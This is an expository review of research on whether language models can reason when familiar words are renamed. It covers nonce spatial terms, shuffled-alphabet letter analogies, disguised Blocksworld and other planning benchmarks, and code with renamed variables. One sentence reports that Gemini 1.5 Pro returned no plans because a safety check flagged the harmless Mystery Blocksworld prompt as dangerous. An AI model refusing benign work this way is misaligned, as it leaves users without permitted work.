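The models had to work out what the invented terms meant from five example stories in the nonce vocabulary, each followed by an equivalent story in English. The prompt contained no glossary. One pair matches "to the absol voure of" with "to the right and below", and another matches "to the eliam voure of" with "up and to the right". Both phrases contain "voure" and both translations include "right", so "voure" should mean right, which leaves "absol" for below and "eliam" for above. A solver has to make several such comparisons before it can begin the spatial problem.

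The vocabulary isn't strictly a consistent renaming, because each of the four basic directions has two nonce names. For example, "voure" and "writent" both mean right. The prompt as printed also seems to contain mistakes. The two versions disagree in three of its 25 sentence pairs, and in one of these "voure" corresponds to six o'clock, or directly below. A careful solver could treat these pairs as errors, but they make the words harder to learn, and the prompt includes no warning about them.

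The one-step scores suggest that vocabulary was the main problem. These questions require almost no reasoning beyond understanding one sentence and sometimes reversing its direction, which both models did correctly in English 99% of the time.

The results on longer stories support the same conclusion for o4-mini. Its nonce score was between 46% and 56% of its English score at every length from one step to ten. If the model had misread about half of the sentences independently, this ratio should have fallen far more on longer stories, since it would read all five sentences correctly only about 3% of the time. The steady ratio suggests instead that o4-mini works out the vocabulary on about half of its attempts and then reasons roughly as well as it does in English. This inference is rough because guessing raises the lower scores, two misreadings can cancel out, and o4-mini took the nonce test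 only once.

The results in Swedish are another reason for caution. On one-step questions in Swedish, GPT-4o scored 0.82 but o4-mini scored only 0.30, lower than its 0.51 with nonce directions. Something other than difficulty learning the Swedish word for "left", perhaps the form of the answers, must have lowered o4-mini's score, and a similar problem could affect the nonce version.

Two changes to the design would separate learning the words from reasoning with them. The simpler change is to give the model a glossary, which would show how much of the drop remains when the words are defined. A glossary might not remove the drop entirely, since the model that Jiang and Zhai tested on "vorpward of" did poorly even with a definition, although it was tested with reasoning switched off.

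The other way is to have the model translate each story into formal facts and leave the deduction to a logic program. McPheat and colleagues did this with the English stories. At ten steps, GPT-4o's accuracy was about 0.9, compared with 0.21 when it answered directly, so in English it could interpret the sentences but failed to combine them. Repeating this with nonce direction words would show whether the model had learned them.

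## Letter analogies with shuffled alphabets

In letter analogies with a shuffled alphabet, the prompt prints the new order of the letters, which serves as a complete glossary. McPheat and colleagues' models had no such glossary for the invented directions.

A letter-string analogy is a puzzle such as "abc is to abd as ijk is to what?" The last letter of "abc" has moved on one place in the alphabet, and the same change turns "ijk" into "ijl". Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in 1985 as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. They have no single correct answer, since the rule could also be "replace the last letter with d", which gives "ijd", but people generally agree on answers like "ijl".

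Now suppose that the alphabet runs in this order:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The puzzle becomes "xyl is to xyk as tnj is to what?" In this order k comes straight after l, so the last letter has again moved on one place. The letter after j is r, so the answer is "tnr". This is a consistent renaming, with x for a, y for b, l for c and so on. But the new names can mislead, because the letters have familiar neighbours. A solver who goes by the ordinary alphabet will notice that k comes just before l and answer "tni".

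### GPT-3 and the undergraduates

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
| Successor | abcd → abce |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde |

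In the simplest problems, the solver applied the change to another string of the same form. Harder problems also required up to three generalisations, such as from single letters to pairs ("iijjkkll") or from letters to numbers.

GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', mainly because it did better on the simplest problems. Both did worse as the number of generalisations grew, and problem types that were hard for the students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to solve analogies without any training on the task.

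Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 may have seen such puzzles in training, since several web pages discuss them. They tested GPT-3 and 121 undergraduates with the shuffled alphabet above and a step of two letters, so that "xylk" became "xylb". The students still did well, but GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change. It did about as well as before only on removing a repeated letter and sorting the letters, where every letter of the answer is already in the string. The larger step alone lowered GPT-3's accuracy on most kinds of problem in the ordinary alphabet, so the shuffling accounts for only part of the drop.

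### Moving some of the letters

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell kept the step at one letter and varied how much they shuffled the alphabet. They took the term "counterfactual task" from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), where it refers to tasks whose usual conditions have been changed, such as arithmetic in base 9.

The researchers made seven shuffled alphabets with 2 letters moved, and seven each with 5, 10 and 20 moved. They used 420 problems for each number of moved letters and 420 for the ordinary alphabet, with each set split evenly among the six kinds of change. Another 40 problems used alphabets of ten symbols. They gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 136 people recruited online, who each worked on 14.

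Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Lewis and Mitchell plotted the scores for each amount of shuffling but did not give the exact numbers. In their graph, people's accuracy stays roughly level from the ordinary alphabet to the symbols. The models' accuracy starts lower, falls when letters are moved, and falls sharply again on symbols. The choice of problems may explain part of that last fall, because the symbol set contained only successor and predecessor problems, which can't be solved without using the new order.

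The wrong answers give more direct evidence of lexical anchoring. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, as in the answer "tni". Very few people did this. This mistake was one of several misapplied rules that together made up about a third of the models' errors, so it can explain only some of them.

Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could use the new alphabets at all, by asking directly for the letter before or after a given one. These percentages of correct answers cover only pairs in which at least one letter had moved, except for the symbol alphabets, where they cover all pairs.

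| Letters moved | GPT-3, next | GPT-3.5, next | GPT-3.5, previous | GPT-4, next | GPT-4, previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 89 | 49 | 100 | 93 |
| 5 | 76 | 95 | 72 | 100 | 97 |
| 10 | 85 | 99 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| 20 | 84 | 98 | 87 | 100 | 98 |
| Symbols | 100 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 could nearly always find the neighbouring letter, yet it solved fewer than half of the analogies. GPT-3.5 had the most trouble finding the previous letter when only two letters had moved. Perhaps it is more likely to revert to the ordinary order when the alphabet is almost ordinary, although this result comes from only 28 questions.

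### Letting the model run code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the shuffled problems require a solver to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which requires counting, and that language models are known to count badly. A model might therefore fail because it counts badly, whatever its ability to reason by analogy.

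To test this, they gave a newer version of GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. They used Hodel and West's alphabet in 60 problems with a step of one letter and 60 with a step of two. For comparison, 99 people solved problems with a one-letter step, and 97 others solved problems with a two-letter step.

In one problem, "qahv" became "qahm", and GPT-4 had to change "kwbf" in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet. The program returned 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second, counting from zero. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places, and a second piece of code produced the correct answer, "kwbt". The prompt had not suggested using code or looking at positions.

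When it could run code, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 60 problems with the smaller step and 30 of the 60 with the larger one. These scores were not reliably different from people's. In the journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 without code scored 21.7%. The code-running version scored 22.5% when they told it not to run code, so the improvement came from the code. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also helped, but it still scored well below both people and the version with code.

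GPT-4 with code did much better on some kinds of problem than on others. It solved 64 of the 80 problems that involved extending a sequence, finding a successor or predecessor, or removing a repeated letter. It solved 6 of the 20 sorting problems and none of the 20 that required fixing a sequence. The failures at fixing a sequence are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because 16 of the answers followed another rule that also fitted the example. Sorting problems are ambiguous in a similar way, since a solver can read the change from "xklyw" to "xylkw" as swapping the second and fourth letters rather than as sorting them.

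The best support for the counting explanation comes from ten problems that extended a sequence by a step of two. GPT-4 got nine wrong, each time treating the step as one without using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the step with code and answered correctly.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the success with code. This version of GPT-4 had training data from after Hodel and West posted their problems, so it could have seen them, but Webb and colleagues got nearly identical results with a new alphabet.

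### Whether finding the next letter is part of the skill

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rejected the counting explanation in a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They argue that a solver only has to work out what it means for one letter to follow another in the printed order, not that b is the 6th letter and p the 21st. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter analogies to avoid arithmetic about the alphabet.

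Letter analogies with a step of one do not seem to require counting. To solve the puzzle about "tnj", a solver has to see that k follows l in the printed alphabet and then find what follows j. GPT-4 could find the next letter when asked, so it probably struggled to recognise "next letter" as the relation between the two strings. Recognising such relations is a large part of what letter analogies test.

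When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters in a shuffled alphabet, with intervals from −2 to 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time. They attribute this to counting, but an interval of one is just the relation "next". GPT-4 could apparently find the second letter when given the first letter and the relation, but could not reliably find the relation when given both letters. The comparison with Lewis and Mitchell's result is rough, because they used an older GPT-4 and moved at most 20 letters.

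A step of two does require some counting, and the code experiment is good evidence that measuring this step was a major obstacle. The experiment also shows that GPT-4 could often infer a rule and apply it to a new string once it had the letters' positions. The low scores therefore don't show that GPT-4 had no capacity for analogy.

But the code also replaced the unfamiliar letter order with the familiar order of the numbers. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 in effect turned the letter problems into number problems, and they consider this arguably human-like, since people also solve unfamiliar problems by mapping them onto familiar ones. Psychologists call such a change re-representation, and Webb and colleagues' first paper described letter analogies as well suited to testing it. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, lists re-representation among the likely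 weaknesses behind the models' drop on new alphabets. It is therefore hard to treat the whole conversion as an auxiliary skill. GPT-4 chose the conversion on its own, which counts in its favour, but it needed a program to carry it out.

A cleaner test would print each letter of the alphabet with its position, as in "x1 y2 l3 k4", and withhold the code. The model would then not have to count, but it would still have to find the relation and apply it.

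### Harder analogies and renamed digits

The larger study by Lewis and Mitchell had 263 participants and added problems with one to three generalisations. People's average score fell from 75% on the simplest problems to 36% with one generalisation and 26% with three. GPT-4's fell from 45% to 27% and then 20%. On the hardest problems, shuffling the alphabet made little difference to people's or models' scores. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the scores were already low and had little room to fall.

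The study also included digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had introduced in their first paper. These are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell left blank, and the solver works out the missing entry from the patterns in the rows and columns. Lewis and Mitchell changed them in two separate ways:

| Solver | Original | Digits replaced by symbols | Blank in a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
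| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Replacing the digits with symbols is an ordinary renaming, and it lowered the models' scores by about two points. The symbol version left out puzzles in which the digits count up or down, because the symbols have no order, so the two sets of puzzles are not perfectly matched. Still, the result suggests that unfamiliar symbols cause little difficulty when the solver only has to tell them apart. The letter analogies are harder because the solver also has to use a new order.

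Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points, although it renamed nothing and left the patterns in the grid unchanged. In the original format the blank is always the last cell, so the answer is the natural continuation of the text, which may make the task easier for a model trained to predict what comes next. Counting positions in an alphabet can't explain this drop. The drop supports Lewis and Mitchell's broader claim that the models' success depended on the usual format of the problems.

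### Newer models

The exchange concerned models from 2022 to early 2024, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Lewis and Mitchell left testing of models trained specifically for reasoning to future work. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (May 2026) still cited the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results for letter analogies.

More recent work on small models suggests that finding a neighbouring letter can be difficult even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a Gemma and a Qwen model on three-letter strings. With two worked examples, both models largely solved the successor problems, but predecessor problems such as "bcd" to "acd" were harder. On the predecessor problems, Gemma got the changed first letter right 23.6% of the time and the unchanged third letter every time.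 A low score with a shuffled alphabet may therefore partly reflect a difficulty that also exists in the ordinary alphabet.

A reasoning model could number the letters of a shuffled alphabet as it reasons and then compare positions, as the code did for GPT-4. This should make the drop much smaller, though step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4 only part of the benefit of code. Finding out how much more a reasoning model gains requires testing it on the shuffled problems.

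## Planning problems with disguised actions and objects

Researchers have given renamed planning problems to both older models and reasoning models. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and the solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A program can check any proposed plan step by step, so nobody has to judge the answers.

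### Blocksworld and its disguises

Blocksworld is a long-established test problem for planning programs. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and a single hand rearranges them. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from the block below. It can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

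Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, used Blocksworld to test language models, and they added disguised versions. The best known is Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pickup" becomes "attack" and "handempty" becomes "harmony". The full vocabulary is:

| Ordinary meaning | Disguised name |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | attack |
| Put a block down on the table | succumb |
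| Stack a block on another | overcome |
| Unstack a block from another | feast |
| Nothing is on top of the block | province |
| The block is on the table | planet |
| The hand is empty | harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | pain |
| One block is on top of another | craves |

In one of their problems, block b is on block c, and the goal is to have c on b. In the disguised version, object b craves object c, and the goal is that c craves b. Four steps solve both:

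| Ordinary step | Disguised step | Facts required (disguised) | Facts made true (disguised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack b from c | Feast b from c | b craves c, province b, harmony | pain b, province c |
| Put down b | Succumb b | pain b | province b, planet b, harmony |
| Pick up c | Attack c | province c, planet c, harmony | pain c |
| Stack c on b | Overcome c from b | pain c, province b | c craves b, province c, harmony |

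The problem remains solvable after the renaming because the prompt lists the facts each action requires and the facts that result from it. After each step, the facts it required are no longer true. A solver can therefore check the disguised plan without knowing what "pain" stands for. For example, attacking c requires harmony, which the first step removed and succumbing b restores.

Names such as "attack" and "feast" are misleading, but Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version that uses random strings instead. In a later version of this disguise, picking up a block is called "u64y1a9apusmslxb". When the same research group later tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses the misleading names, the model returned no plans because a safety check had flagged the prompt as possibly dangerous.

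Disguised planning problems are older than language models. Drew McDermott introduced them at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowledge of a particular domain. A classical planner, which searches systematically through possible action sequences, treats names only as labels, so the original and disguised versions are the same problem to it.

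### GPT-4 and the early record

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With no solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 ordinary problems, 1 with misleading names and none with random strings. The *PlanBench* paper gives 26 and 12 for the two disguises. Those figures come from prompts with one solved problem in the same vocabulary. The 2023 study reports results for both kinds of prompt, along with some variations:

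| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one example with every step explained | 214 | 54 | not reported |
| Formal notation, no example | 106 | 3 | not reported |
| Formal notation, one example | 75 | 17 | not reported |

An example helps with the disguised problems partly because it shows what an answer looks like, and it may also supply most of the answer. In one sample prompt from *PlanBench*, the solved example is the four-step plan above, and the next problem can be solved with the same four actions in the same order, applied to different objects. A model could solve it by copying the example's plan and changing the object letters.

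The two English prompts differ in more than their names. The ordinary version explains the rules in everyday sentences, such as "I can only put down a block that I am holding", while the disguised version lists required and resulting facts. Some of the drop could come from that drier description. In PDDL, the standard formal notation for planning problems, both versions use the same format. GPT-4 still solved only 3 problems with the disguised names, compared with 106 with the ordinary ones, so the names mattered a great deal.

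Further tests in the 2023 study indicate that GPT-4's plans for the disguised problems were rarely close to correct. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems from each version that GPT-4 had failed and had a plan checker report its errors to it for up to fifteen rounds. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only 5 of those with misleading names. They also gave GPT-4's plans to a program that repairs faulty plans. The program needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from an empty plan, 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's plans for the ordinary problems, and 16.1 when it started from those for the disguised problems, so the plans for the disguised problems didn't help.

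Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning shouldn't depend on what things are called. The results are good evidence of lexical anchoring in GPT-4, since the prompts defined everything and the score still fell almost to zero. The general premise is less secure, because the Wason task shows that people's reasoning also depends partly on content. 39 of 50 people solved an ordinary Blocksworld problem, but nobody in that comparison attempted a disguised one, so the study doesn't show how much people's scores would drop.

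The result for explained steps also deserves more weight than it received. In that prompt, the example stated the situation before and after each action and why the action was allowed, and GPT-4 had to answer in the same way. This made almost no difference to ordinary problems, but it roughly doubled the number of disguised problems solved, from 26 to 54. That was still only 9% of them, and Valmeekam and colleagues did not consider it a significant improvement. Even so, the result suggests that writing down the situation after each step is most useful when the names don't help, and reasoning models do much more of this.

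Newer models without such training got better at ordinary Blocksworld but not at the disguised version. In tests the group published in September 2024, the open model Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 of the ordinary problems without an example but only 5 of those with misleading names. Under the same conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 329 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. No model of this kind reached 5% on the disguised problems, with or without an example. If the models had improved on the ordinary problems because they had become better at searching for plans, they should have improved somewhat on the disguised ones too.

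### A planner trained on ordinary names

Those models had no special training in planning. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2-7B, on 4,000 solved problems from each of eight planning domains, all with ordinary names. The model produced valid plans for 98.5% of new Blocksworld problems of the same length as those in training, but for none of the Blocksworld problems with misleading names. It also failed every disguised problem in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane.

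The researchers also used a looser standard, counting a plan as executable if every action was permitted when its turn came, even if the plan didn't reach the goal. None of the plans for the disguised problems met this standard either. The model often repeated actions from its training domains that were irrelevant to the problem in the prompt.

The model also produced no valid plans in two domains that were new to it but had ordinary names, so its failure on disguised problems was partly a failure to handle unfamiliar domains. But about 20% of its plans in the new domains were executable, and this rose to 75.5% when the researchers shuffled the order of the sentences in the training problems. Adding descriptions of what each action requires and changes raised it to 100%. None of the training methods they tried raised the share of executable plans for disguised problems above zero, so the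 disguise evidently caused difficulty beyond that of a new domain.

Unlike symbol tuning, this training kept the same names throughout, so Qwen2-7B could rely on them without penalty and still learn to produce nearly perfect plans. Its 98.5% score is therefore weak evidence that it learned the relations between actions rather than only which named action tends to follow which.

### o1 and the translation back to blocks

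OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. About a week later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported its results on the 600 problems, without solved examples in the prompt:

| Version | Solved by o1-preview | Share solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 587 | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Misleading names | 317 | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
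| Random strings | 224 | 37.3% | 111 seconds |

The smaller o1-mini solved 340 ordinary problems and 115 with misleading names.

With misleading names, o1-preview's score fell 45 points and GPT-4's fell about 35. But o1-preview still solved more than half of the disguised problems, while GPT-4 solved almost none. The drop alone would make GPT-4 look less dependent on names than o1-preview, because a model that starts with a low score can't drop far.

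The researchers generated new random strings because Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022 and o1-preview might have been trained on it. But they also changed the prompt format to one with complete formal descriptions, and GPT-4 had solved only half as many ordinary problems in formal notation as in English. The difference between 317 and 224 could therefore come from the strings, the format or prior exposure to the misleading version.

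With random strings, o1-preview also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, an error it never made with ordinary names. It recognised fewer of the problems that really were impossible, 16% compared with 27% with ordinary names. On problems with misleading names, a solved example had helped GPT-4 but lowered o1-preview's score from 317 to 247.

Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the early version of o1-preview had a limit on how much it could reason about each problem. If so, the limit would have lowered its score more on the disguised problems, which took it two to three times as long. The model also struggled with longer ordinary problems. It scored 23.6% on 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps, so its near-perfect score on small problems didn't mean that it had mastered Blocksworld.

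The same paper describes a control in which the prompt translates Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary terms. After the disguised rules, it tells the model to think of the objects as alphabet blocks and gives the ordinary meaning of every fact and action. For example, "harmony" means "my hand isn't holding anything". The model may plan in terms of blocks but must give its answer in the disguised terms.

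With the translation, GPT-4's score rose only to 10%, so most of the drop remained. The score should have returned to about 35% if GPT-4's only problem had been failing to recognise Blocksworld. GPT-4 could solve many of the ordinary problems, but it rarely managed to translate, plan and translate back in one answer. The researchers did not report this control for o1-preview, so it's unclear how much of the newer model's drop a translation would have removed.

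### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

PlanBench problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and a revised version included models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans exceeded 1,000 steps.

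Besides Blocksworld, the domains are:

- Childsnack, making and serving sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies;
- Floortile, painting a pattern on floor tiles with robots;
- Miconic, taking passengers to their floors in a lift;
- Rovers, collecting samples and images with planetary vehicles;
- Sokoban, pushing boxes onto marked squares;
- Spanner, collecting spanners and tightening nuts;
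- Transport, delivering packages by road.

For the renamed version of each task, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all the actions, facts and objects with random strings. Both versions were written in PDDL, so the rules had the same form. The prompt also contained a checklist of common mistakes and a solved problem from each of two other domains. The models had one attempt per task. Unlike GPT-4 in some of the letter analogies, they couldn't run code or use other tools. A plan counted only if a standard checking program confirmed that it worked.

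| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings | Drop, in points | Share of its successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none to lose |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 | 0% |

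The last column is the net loss as a share of the tasks solved with ordinary names. For models with low scores, this is more informative than the drop in points, since GPT-4.1's drop of 5.6 points took its score to zero.

Scorpion Maidu won the part of the 2023 competition in which any valid plan counts. Renaming doesn't affect its search or that of the two other classical planners in the comparison, which solved 227 and 204 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners when the names were ordinary, and three fewer than the best planner when the names were random strings. The planners had half an hour per task on one processor and often needed only seconds, so the language models used far more computing to get their results.

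OpenAI's models improved quickly on renamed tasks. GPT-4.1, like earlier models, solved some ordinary tasks but no renamed ones. GPT-5, from the same year, solved 152 renamed tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning is the likely cause. The results for o1-preview are consistent with this, as are those for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 solved about two-fifths fewer tasks when they were renamed, but still solved 93.

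The effect of renaming varied widely between domains. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 tasks solved to 3 in Blocksworld, but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost twelve tasks in Childsnack and gained ten in Spanner. Renaming gives a solver no new information, so such gains presumably reflect chance or a change in how the model approached the tasks. With one attempt per task, and no figures for how many individual tasks changed from solved to unsolved or back, it's hard to tell how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 14-task loss is also due to chance. GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance.

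Scores also understate the effect of renaming on Gemini 3.1 Pro because the model used considerably more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536. Familiar names evidently reduced the reasoning it needed even on tasks it could solve without them. The same was true of o1-preview, which took twice as long with misleading names. Limiting both versions of the tasks to the shorter reasoning time would probably produce a larger drop in scores.

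### Recognising the problem behind the disguise

A model could also do well on renamed tasks by recognising the familiar domain. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before its answers. They found that it often named the original domain even though random strings had replaced every name. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the grid and the rules for pushing boxes.

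Recognizing a disguised problem can help because the model may already know a method for solving it. In Blocksworld, one simple method is to move every block to the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this method, which produces longer plans than necessary, but any valid plan counted as correct.

The model consistently recognised four of the domains and never the other four. Its results can therefore be split into two groups:

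| Domain | Recognised when renamed | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| **All recognised** | | **104** | **97** | **−7** |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 | −1 |
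| **All unrecognised** | | **141** | **134** | **−7** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the renamed domains, but recognition doesn't explain most of its score. More than half of the renamed tasks it solved came from domains it never identified. It had a net loss of seven tasks in the recognised domains (7% of its successes there) and seven in the others (5%). If its success on renamed tasks had depended mainly on recognition, it should have lost far more in the domains it didn't recognise.

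The comparison is limited because the two groups contain different domains, and those in the unrecognised group may be less sensitive to names. Plans in Spanner and Childsnack repeat a few actions for each nut or child, which may be easy to continue under any names. The gain in Transport also affects the recognised group's total, since the other three domains in that group lost eleven tasks between them. A model may also draw on knowledge of a familiar domain without naming it in its written reasoning, so "never recognised" means only that the model never mentioned the domain there.

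Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld even from random strings, so relabelling may not prevent newer models from recognising a disguised problem. *AlgoPilot* (2026) includes Mystery Blocksworld among its tasks and describes the relabelling as preventing direct recognition of the domain, which was a reasonable assumption for earlier models. The misleading version may also be recognisable by the words "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome", which have been public for several years. In program code, familiar names can similarly serve as cues for recalling a known solution.

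### Renaming a few words at a time

All of these comparisons replace every name at once. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi varied the share of names replaced. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, 40 Blocksworld problems with none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the names of actions and facts replaced by meaningless strings. The problems and the lengths of their shortest solutions were the same at every level.

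| Names replaced | Problems solved | Share solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 of 40 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The total drop was 27.5 points, or eleven problems. The confidence intervals are wide, and those for the first and last rows overlap slightly. Because both rows use the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would be more sensitive. The sample is still too small to establish the shape of the decline, and Debnath and colleagues rely only on the difference between the first and last rows.

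The model did no better with a quarter of the familiar names left than with none. If the names had helped mainly by revealing that the problem was Blocksworld, the score should have stayed high as long as a few words such as "stack" remained. The result fits the idea that each name helped the model keep track of the action or fact it referred to, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 40 problems.

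Qwen never refused to answer. Its additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions that weren't permitted at that point in the plan. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary, but some of it may come from copying errors instead of planning errors. An action also counted as a failure if its name didn't appear in the renamed rules, so a model that chose the right action but miscopied its name would fail. Long meaningless strings are easier to miscopy than "stack". The paper doesn't report how many such errors occurred, so their share of the drop is unknown.

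### The claim that models cannot plan

Debnath and colleagues start from the view that language models perform poorly at classical planning, citing studies of models from 2022 and 2023. The renaming results once strongly supported this view. The argument was that reasoning should work under any names, so models whose success disappeared when the names changed weren't reasoning. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati still described the scores of models such as Llama 3.1 on disguised problems as a sign of "approximate retrieval", meaning finding something close to a remembered answer. They made an exception for o1-preview, which they called an approximate reasoner.

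The argument's factual premise no longer holds for the newest models in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved renamed tasks, and these were far larger than the ones GPT-4 had failed. GPT-5 is an intermediate case. It solved a quarter fewer tasks when they were renamed, so it clearly used the names, but it still solved 152. A model can use names as hints and still be able to plan. The old argument didn't allow for this because the models it concerned scored so close to zero.

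Renaming tests don't address other objections to using language models as planners. The models can't guarantee a correct plan, and they use far more computing than a classical planner. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a plan worked, and they note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Some domains also remain hard for language models whatever names are used. In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 tasks with ordinary names and 15 with random strings, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The gap was nearly as wide with ordinary names, so unfamiliar words can't be the main reason for it.

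## Programs with renamed variables and functions

The names in a program are mostly for human readers. Here is a short function in the programming language Python:

```python
def count_overdue_bills(due_days, today):
    overdue = 0
    for day in due_days:
        if day < today:
            overdue += 1
    return overdue
```

And here is the same function with placeholder names:

```python
def method1(var1, var2):
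    var3 = 0
    for var4 in var1:
        if var4 < var2:
            var3 += 1
    return var3
```

Given the list [3, 8, 12] and the number 10, both versions return 2, because two numbers in the list are below 10. Consistent renaming can't change the output, since the two versions are alpha-equivalent. But a reader can tell only from the first version that the function counts late bills, since the second could equally count exam marks below the pass mark.

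Renaming a program's variables and functions leaves everything needed to predict its output, but it may remove the only evidence of what the program is for. If a model predicts outputs less accurately after renaming, that is a failure of the model, whereas a worse summary of the program's purpose may only reflect the missing information.

### Describing what a program is for

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, ran both tests. One of their examples is a Python class (a bundle of related functions and data) that implements the game Minesweeper, with names such as "MinesweeperGame", "sweep" and "check_won". Given the original code, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly described a Minesweeper game and how a player wins it. Given the renamed code, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game.

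They then compared summaries of two collections of programs. ClassEval contains classes written for practical purposes, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-competition problems. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Classes, original | Classes, renamed | Competition code, original | Competition code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
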